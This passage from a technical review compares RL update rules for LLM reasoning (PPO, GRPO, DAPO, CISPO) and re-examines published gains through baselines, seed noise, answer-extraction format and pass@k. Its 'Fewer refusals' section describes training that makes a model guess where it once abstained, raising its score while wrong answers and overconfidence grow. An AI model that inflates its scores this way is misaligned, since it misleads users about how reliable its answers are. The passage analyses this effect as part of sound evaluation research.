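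These errors do not push the policy in the wrong direction. Wrong answers had an advantage of zero in the groups that dropped out. Including those groups brings the average for wrong answers to −0.0875, which is seven-eighths of the true value, just as 0.79 is seven-eighths of 0.90. GRPO's average update, before division by the standard deviation, is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the exact update for every question. The current version of the paper acknowledges that the group's mean is unbiased when all groups are counted.

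Yang and colleagues also propose a correction, HA-DW, which tracks the policy's recent success rate. On questions with a lower success rate than that, it gives more weight to correct answers and less to wrong ones, and it does the reverse on easier questions. It raised average mathematics scores by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three update rules. The gain more likely comes from the new weighting than from removing a bias, since the average update already had the right direction.

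### With and without a critic

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes updates less noisy without changing their average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that reduces noise the most is the expected reward for the prompt. PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean both estimate this expected reward.

A critic can also make predictions partway through a response, so different tokens can receive different credit. Lian sets out the usual calculation:

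$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the calculation extends. Suppose a response has two steps. The critic predicts 0.25 at the start and 0.80 after the first step, and the final answer earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the first step has an advantage of 0.55 and the second 0.20. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are 0.75 and 0.20. GRPO would give both steps the same advantage. But if the critic's predictions are wrong, PPO credits the wrong steps.

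As for computational requirements, *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) lists four models in a typical PPO set-up: the policy, the critic, a reward model and the reference copy. With rule-based rewards, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference copy.

PPO's critic seems to bring little benefit at small scale. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown number puzzle for 250 steps, with a reward weighted nine-tenths on accuracy and one-tenth on format. PPO reached a reward of 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747. The result may differ for long responses, where GRPO's practice of giving every token the same credit is cruder. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mention VAPO, a form of PPO with a pretrained critic, which outperformed GRPO and DAPO in its developers' tests.

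### What the variants change

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is one of the most widely used variants of GRPO. The table compares it with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO:

| | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baseline | Critic's prediction | Group's mean reward | Group's mean reward | Group's mean reward |
| Advantage divided by | Often the batch's standard deviation | Group's standard deviation | Nothing | Group's standard deviation |
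| Token scores divided by | Nothing in the formula, response length in much of the code | Response length | A constant | Total length of the group's responses |
| Clipping | Same distance up and down | Same distance up and down | Same distance up and down | Higher upper limit |
| Uniform groups | No groups | Kept, with zero advantage | Kept, with zero advantage | Replaced with new prompts |
| Cut-off responses | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | Ignored or penalised |
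| KL penalty | Usually in the reward | In the objective | None | None |

DAPO removes the length bias within a group, since all the group's tokens share one divisor, but it still divides by the standard deviation. It usually clips the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28, so a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.0256 before clipping stops it, instead of 0.024 under the ordinary upper limit of 1.2. The higher limit is meant to keep the policy sampling unlikely tokens, because ordinary clipping tends to concentrate it on likely ones, as the experiments with random rewards showed.

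If a response reaches the length limit before giving an answer, an ordinary verifier counts it as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO can leave such responses out of the update, or it can subtract a penalty that grows as the response approaches the limit. Khatri and colleagues write the penalty as

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}-1,\,-1,\,0\right)$$

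where $|y|$ is the response's length, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ the width of the penalty zone. With their limit of 14,000 tokens and zone of 2,000, a response of 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses 0.5, and one of 14,000 loses 1.

DAPO also drops the KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls the penalty counterproductive in long training runs, where the policy has to move far from its starting point.

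### Comparisons on the same model and data

A fair test of update rules uses the same model, data and evaluation for each rule. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with three rules and tested it on four general benchmarks. Yang's team trained three other models on mathematics, and the table gives each model's average score over five mathematics benchmarks. Their comparison included GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's ratio.

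| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 50.3 | 50.8 | – | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 25.1 | 24.7 | – | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | BBH | 36.8 | 36.9 | – | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 27.1 | 28.2 | – | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Five benchmarks | – | 46.5 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Five benchmarks | – | 49.6 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
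| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Five benchmarks | – | 25.7 | 24.9 | 26.5 |

DAPO scores highest or ties for highest in six of the seven rows, but most of its leads are under a point. GSPO ranks first on one of Yang's models, second on another and last on the third.

The DAPO in Lian's rows also omits dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's main features, which replaces groups whose responses all receive the same reward. Lian turned it off because it added more than 25% to the time per step and accuracy was better without it. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove the correct responses from a group and so reinforce the best of the bad ones. But Khatri's team describes DAPO as replacing whole groups, so this explanation fits only a program that filters individual responses.

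*Tricks or Traps?* tested techniques one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models and aligned versions, which had already had further training to follow instructions. Several effects depended on the starting model:

- Giving every token equal weight helped the base 8B model, but averaging within each response first mostly worked better for the aligned one.
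- Raising the upper clipping limit did little for the base models and sometimes hurt them, while it helped the aligned ones. The best limit was 1.32 for the aligned 4B model and 1.28 for the 8B model.
- Ignoring cut-off responses helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and made little difference with a limit of 20,000.

Lite PPO combines two techniques that had worked on base models. It normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and it gives every token equal weight. On the base models, it outperformed GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO, both of which collapsed in some runs after peaking.

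Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic. It uses PPO's clipped objective, as GRPO does, so it is close to GRPO with two divisions changed and no KL penalty. The result suggests that DAPO's extra features are often unnecessary for base models, but it does not show whether a critic helps. The test also favoured Lite PPO, because the team chose its two techniques for their performance on the same models and benchmarks. The results are smoothed curves, and the published configuration lists a single random seed.

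### Why separate papers cannot rank close variants

Suppose one paper reports that its variant beats GRPO by 2 points, and another reports that a different variant beats GRPO by 1 point. If each paper trained each model once, and scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, then each lead has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the difference between the two leads has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The first variant's apparent advantage of 1 point is only half a standard deviation. With eight runs of every model, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.7 points, which is still too large to tell which variant is better.

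Systematic differences between the papers, such as how well each team tuned GRPO, would remain even with more runs. In Lian's experiments, GRPO did best with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01 and much worse with 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. A new variant without a KL penalty could therefore beat GRPO with a coefficient of 0.04 even if the variant's other changes had no effect.

Changing the starting model can reverse a result, as *Tricks or Traps?* found for token weighting. Evaluation settings can also affect scores more than the update rule does. When Lian tested one small reasoning model on MATH-500, raising the limit on response length from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens increased its score from 52.2% to 73.4%. The three update rules Lian compared differed by 0.7 points on MATH.

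Update rules with the same name can differ between papers. Khatri's version of DAPO drops uniform groups without replacing them and uses an upper clipping limit of 1.26, while Lian's keeps the uniform groups, so the two papers' DAPO scores come from different procedures.

### Separating the ceiling from the speed

Two rules can also change places as training continues. To separate how fast a method learns from how far it can go, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run:

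$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of training, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The team mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers to each. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In three repeats of one recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so the team treats differences up to 0.02 as noise.

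Two of their runs show how the ranking can change with compute. With a batch size of 768, the ceiling was 0.610, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 and $B$ was 1.92. With a batch size of 2,048, they were 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. If both runs had started at a pass rate of 0.30, the formula would give 60% for the smaller batch and 53% for the larger after 16,000 GPU-hours, and 61% and 64% after 100,000. Stopping early would therefore lead to the wrong choice of batch size. Results on the held-out problems can also hide the larger batch's advantage, because smaller-batch runs kept improving on those problems after progress on outside benchmarks had stalled.

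The team first tested individual choices in short runs with a basic recipe. They then combined the best choices into a full recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours:

| Choice | Short runs, basic recipe | Long runs, full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, faster learning |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
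| Batch's standard deviation instead of the group's | Similar results | Similar ceiling |
| Tokens averaged over the prompt's responses together, not response by response | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |

CISPO also limits updates, but it caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token from the update, as ordinary clipping does. The difference in speed was moderate, with $B$ at 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO's loss. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ were the same for both, DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the total gain.

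The precision setting matters because one program generates the rollouts and another trains on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The ratio $w$ can therefore differ from 1 even when the policy has not changed. Higher precision reduces this mismatch. The precision setting had an effect of 9 points in the short runs, which is larger than any gap between update rules in the previous table, but few readers would think to check it in a paper about a new rule.

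According to Khatri and colleagues, rules like GRPO and DAPO benefit most from the higher precision. DAPO's loss may therefore have looked worse than CISPO's in the short runs partly because of a numerical fault that the full recipe corrected. The short runs are also weaker evidence about ceilings because their ceilings are extrapolated. Most lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500.

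Some differences between rules seem real at scale, mainly in stability and tuning. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the ceiling itself, whereas CISPO gave almost the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO reached a good ceiling, but several of its runs suddenly broke down. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the much larger Llama-4 Scout. Scout also did better with the higher precision, even in the full recipe. The team's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses reached the length limit, so a shorter comparison would have missed the failure.

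## Published gains measured again under common conditions

Comparisons between update rules at least start every rule from the same model. A claim about how much reinforcement learning adds also depends on that model's score before training, and published scores for the same starting model can differ by more than the gains claimed for most new methods.

### Disputed starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on training with a single example and three on rewarding a model's own confidence. It compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Alibaba's official figure or a standardised one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model, and in several cases the official or standardised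 figure was higher than the paper's score after training. Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable temperature, a short output limit or a parser that misses correct answers. If so, training may mainly have taught the model to cope with the evaluation.

The gain from random rewards depends heavily on the baseline score. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert's group measured 64.3%. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points over the first baseline and 6.5 over the second. With the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from format rewards disappears because the model trained on them scored 63.2%.

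This subtraction mixes scores from two harnesses (the software and settings used to produce a score). A commenter on the post objected that a better harness might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, which would leave the original gain intact. The post's three authors agreed that using one harness for all models would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models from the papers had not been released.

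Shao and colleagues now link to trained models from the *Spurious Rewards* code repository and provide a command for evaluating them. Yan's group used such models in its search for memorisation, and anyone could run the base model and the random-reward model through the same evaluation harness. Exact scores are harder to reproduce because, as Shao's team warns, they depend on the type of graphics processor even at temperature 0. The team specifies one type for the base model and another for the trained ones.

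Oat-Zero-7B, which has the same base model and was trained with correct rewards, gives some idea of what such a test would find. Hochlehnert's group measured 79.4% for it, close to the 78.5% that Shao's team measured for its own correct-reward model. The two harnesses therefore seem to give similar scores for trained models but different scores for the untrained one, which suggests that the random-reward gain is nearer 6 points than 21. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two training recipes differed. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the Spurious Rewards team, also reports that the findings held under several prompts. Alibaba's own figure of 55.4% for the base model doesn't settle the matter, because it is for the full MATH test with four worked examples in the prompt.

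Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and ran no models, so their post shows that the gains are uncertain, not that they are absent. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) wrongly describes the post as having tried to replicate the seven papers and found no improvements. The paper also cites a review that found the same problem outside language models. Of 76 papers that claimed to solve differential equations faster with machine learning, 60 underreported how well the older methods perform.

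Sometimes the starting score is low in any harness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, report 1.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.0% after ordinary GRPO. Hochlehnert's group also measured only 3.3% for this base model, but 57.5% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Base models learn to continue text, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a plausible continuation of an exam question can be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake. Such an output is not a failed attempt at the problem. Most of the 55-point rise therefore probably comes from the model switching from continuing text to answering questions, and the instruction-tuned model is a more informative baseline. The advantage over GRPO that Wang and colleagues claim for their own method does not depend on the base score, but it is only 1.0 to 1.9 points.

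### What one evaluation can resolve

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software samples. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent sampling cannot give a 30-problem test a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points. In their final results, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 points on MATH-500.

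One formula separates this run-to-run variation from the effect of the examiners' choice of problems. Suppose that a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that these probabilities average $\bar p$ over a large pool of similar problems. If the test has $n$ problems from this pool and the model attempts each one once, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{var}(p_i)}{n}$$

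The first term on the right is the variance from random variation between runs, and the second is the variance from the choice of problems. With 30 problems and an average accuracy of 30%, the total standard deviation is 8.4 points. If variation between runs accounts for 4.8 points, as it did for R1-Distill-1.5B, the choice of problems accounts for 6.9. (These don't sum to 8.4 because only variances add.) Averaging many runs removes the variation between runs but not the 6.9 points from the choice of problems.

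When two models take the same test, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels in the difference between their scores, because a hard problem lowers both. A gain on a particular set of 30 problems can therefore be clear even if neither score is a good estimate for AIME problems in general. The gain may still not extend to other problems. In Hochlehnert's evaluation, Oat-Zero-7B beat its base model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Contamination of the older problems is one possible reason.

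Averaging over more seeds does not remove the effects of the set-up. Hochlehnert's group found differences of up to 8 points between five computing clusters. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4.4 points through chance alone, so the hardware probably contributed. Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, and a tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of a long solution.

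Low output limits also reduced accuracy by cutting solutions short. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, while the Qwen2.5-Math base models may do better without one, so using the same prompt for every model can favour some models over others. For their final results, Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the temperature and top-p separately for each model and chose a suitable template. This is fairer to each model, though tuning on the test problems can slightly inflate all the scores.

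### Which scores held up

Tu and colleagues used more uniform conditions. They tested released models with one family of prompts, one verifier and 32 samples per problem, and compared the results with the published scores. Their full results also include the models from which the others were trained. Subtracting those scores gives the gains in the last two columns:

| Model | Published, AIME 2024 | Tu's score | Starting model, same set-up | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
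|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 15.6 | +35.9 | +27.8 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | 31.2 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 | +13.2 | +12.6 |
| AceReason-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | 67.8 | +9.5 | +17.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 31.2 | +7.4 | +6.5 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

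The remeasured scores for DAPO-Qwen-32B and AceReason-14B were within 1.6 points of the published ones, about as close as sampling variation allows. A weak base model does not fully explain DAPO's large gain, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored only 17.2% on AIME 2024.

Open-RS3, the model from the $42 project that Raschka describes, scored 15.8 points lower when measured again, level with its starting model. Hochlehnert's group likewise found a gain of only 1.0 point. A single lucky run is unlikely to explain the published score, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the average the group measured. Something in the original set-up must have differed as well.

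Polaris-7B scored 6.1 points below its published result in the new evaluation but was still 13.2 points ahead of its starting model. Six of the 14 published results that Tu and colleagues rechecked, on AIME and other benchmarks, came out higher. They warn that some of the published figures use different metrics or sampling settings, so the differences do not measure how much each paper exaggerated.

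The two re-evaluations found similar gains on AIME 2024 for DeepScaleR (8.3 and 7.4 points) but not for STILL-3 (6.0 and 0.3). Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, although the standard error of their 6-point difference, with ten runs per model, is only 2.3. One of their figures compares ten-run averages with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a test. In the results from Tu's group, all six scores for Oat-Zero-7B correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which suggests one attempt per problem instead of the stated 32.

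Hochlehnert's group concludes that reinforcement learning brings only modest gains and that instruction tuning usually does better. This fits the Open-RS models but not all of the group's own results. On MATH-500, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scored 83.9%, compared with 64.6% for its base model and 77.1% for the instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2024, all three models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 22.7% and 30.7%, while the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 15.7%.

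### The same answer in a different place

Running two models through one harness is not enough if the harness reads one model's answers better than the other's. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect by generating answers from base models and their trained successors and scoring the same text twice. The first score came from an answer extractor in public evaluation or training code, which often looks for the answer in a LaTeX box. The second came from an extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in a plain sentence. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the gain according to the second, the share due to format is

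$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored with an extractor that reads only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the second extractor. The change in answer format therefore accounts for 68% of the 30.6-point gain. The base model often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained model put the B in a box.

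Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the second extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%. The 82% covers only comparisons with a clearly positive gain, and including all comparisons with a reported gain or loss lowers it to 75%. Lyu also applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks whose developers don't use them, so these percentages cannot simply be subtracted from published gains.

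On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, however, format accounted for almost none of the gain. The base and trained models both put nearly all their readable answers in boxes. The disagreement over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score is therefore more likely to come from the prompt than from the extractor, at least if the model behaved similarly under the prompts in that dispute. Format also explained almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe.

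Training with a reward for format alone is another way to estimate how much of a gain comes from formatting. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on synthetic logic problems and tested them on eight other benchmarks. With the same training budget, neither format rewards nor random rewards reproduced the gains from correct rewards. Responses grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600 under correct rewards but shrank under the other two. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined changes inside the network and found that about 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when training mostly changed formatting. A modest gain in reasoning built up later. The gain from a short run may therefore come almost entirely from formatting changes that a better prompt could have produced.

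### Fewer refusals

Guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 180 right, for a score of 18%. After training, it attempts all 1,000. It still gets 180 of the original 600 right and guesses 40 of the other 400 correctly. Its score rises to 22%, although it is no better at the questions it attempted before, and its wrong answers increase from 420 to 780. If the scoring deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the model's total would fall from 75 points to 25.

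The usual reward encourages this change, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. Some rewards encourage it more strongly. Wang and colleagues give −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format, so a refusal without a box would presumably receive twice the penalty of a wrong answer in a box.

On the factual questions that all the models in a group had attempted, Tu and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

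$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 20% of the time has an error of 0.60.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
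| The same size, trained on R1's outputs | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same size, trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The 32-billion-parameter models almost stopped leaving questions unanswered, but their accuracy on shared questions barely changed. Imitating R1's outputs produced nearly the whole drop in unanswered questions, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter models. With reinforcement learning, calibration error at 14 billion parameters rose from 0.598 to 0.684. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the 14-billion-parameter model became more confident (from 72% to 78%) while its accuracy fell, whereas R1 was less confident than V3 (66% versus 77%) and more accurate.

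Tu's group counts a question as unanswered when its software finds no answer. Some of these responses may contain answers in unexpected places, like those Lyu found, so the number of true refusals may be smaller.

### Repeating the training

All of these checks repeat the evaluation of a finished model. An evaluation seed changes which answers that model samples, whereas a training seed changes the rollouts and often the order of the data, and so produces a different model. Let $\sigma_E$ be the standard deviation between evaluation runs of one model and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation between models from different training runs. With $m$ training runs and $k$ evaluation runs of each resulting model, the variance of the average score is

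$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{mk}$$

For a model with an evaluation standard deviation of 4.8 points, averaging 32 evaluation runs reduces the error from evaluation to 0.85 points. But only more training runs can reduce the error from variation between training runs. *RLiD* (2026), a paper on training language agents, states, "Three decoding streams do not substitute for independent training seeds." The two re-evaluations thus show that one released DeepScaleR model is better than its starting point, but not that training again with the same recipe would work as well.

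Few papers on reasoning repeat their training runs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, audited 42 papers on assigning credit for a reward to parts of a response. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. The 42 papers are not a random sample, but other papers describe the same practice. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) and *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) both say they did not repeat runs because of the cost, and *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) says that error bars are "rarely reported" in this field.

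Several papers from 2026 do repeat their training, and their results suggest that some small gains are real. Each row of the table compares a new method with GRPO or DAPO, using the same training seeds for both:

| New method and task | Lead for each training seed, in points |
|---|---|
| VEPO, six mathematics benchmarks, 1.5B model | +2.1, +2.4, +2.1 |
| VEPO, the same benchmarks, 7B model | +2.3, +2.4, +1.9 |
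| VEP-RL, 14 visual benchmarks | +3.2, +3.7, +2.5 |
| NC-GRPO, visual reasoning | +1.0, +0.7 |
| Cue-GRPO, AIME pass@1 | −0.1, +1.0, −0.5 |

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) introduces VEPO, which has a small but consistent lead of about 2 points. Scores for the same method varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.6 points. VEP-RL's lead in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) is similarly consistent. Averaging over many benchmarks helps by removing much of the evaluation noise that a single AIME score would contain.

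The last row, from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), shows the risk of relying on one seed. The main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point lead, and a paper with only that run would have reported an improvement in pass@1 that two further runs reversed. The method's lead in pass@256 appeared with all three seeds. A significance test on a single pair of models would not show that the pass@1 lead depended on the seed, because such tests compare "specific checkpoints, not seed distributions", as *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), the source of NC-GRPO, notes.

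Repeating training with different seeds can support one claim about a method while undermining another. *QLPO* (2026) tests a method for shortening responses. Over three seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0% accuracy with this method and 68.7% with GRPO. The standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.5 points, so the accuracies are indistinguishable. But the method cut the average response from 9,256 tokens to 6,753, far more than variation between seeds could explain.

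Training noise can also be much larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, using a different seed each time, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was about twice the benchmark's sampling error, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any single-run difference between data sets or recipes that they had been trying to interpret. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example solutions, so the figure does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only three runs, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

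Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of training runs that each method needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level,

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With their standard deviation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. Reinforcement-learning results averaged over several benchmarks can be much less noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a 1-point lead takes about six runs per method. Detecting the 0.3-point difference in accuracy between *QLPO* and GRPO would take nearly 60.

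## One answer or many: the dispute over pass@k

Repeating the training runs can show that a gain in pass@1 is real, but not whether the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. Researchers usually investigate this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base model often matches or overtakes the trained one.

### How the curves cross

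Drawing only k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn without replacement from the n are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of this estimator, warns against the shortcut of substituting the measured success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, so its true pass@5 is 67.2%. With ten samples, the estimator averages 67.2%, while the shortcut averages 59.4%.

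Now take two problems. The base model solves each of them 20% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model scores higher with up to three attempts, and the base model scores higher with four or more. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 16 answers, for instance by running a program's tests.

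### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The base and trained models had the same prompt, temperature and token limit, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

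The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and adds no new reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did beat its base at every k, which suggests that new solutions have to come from a teacher.

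Their most controlled experiment gives a more modest picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
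| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 450 the model's pass@256 on the held-out problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, and was still falling. But on MATH-500 the model was slightly ahead of the base model at step 150, and so were the models trained with five other update rules. The curves therefore do not always cross, and whether they do can depend on when training stops.

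### Lucky guesses

A base model can also reach the right answer at large k without solving the problem. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so pure guessing would be right in 0.1% of attempts, giving a 23% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Beyond Pass@k*, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. For a similar reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no results beyond k = 32.

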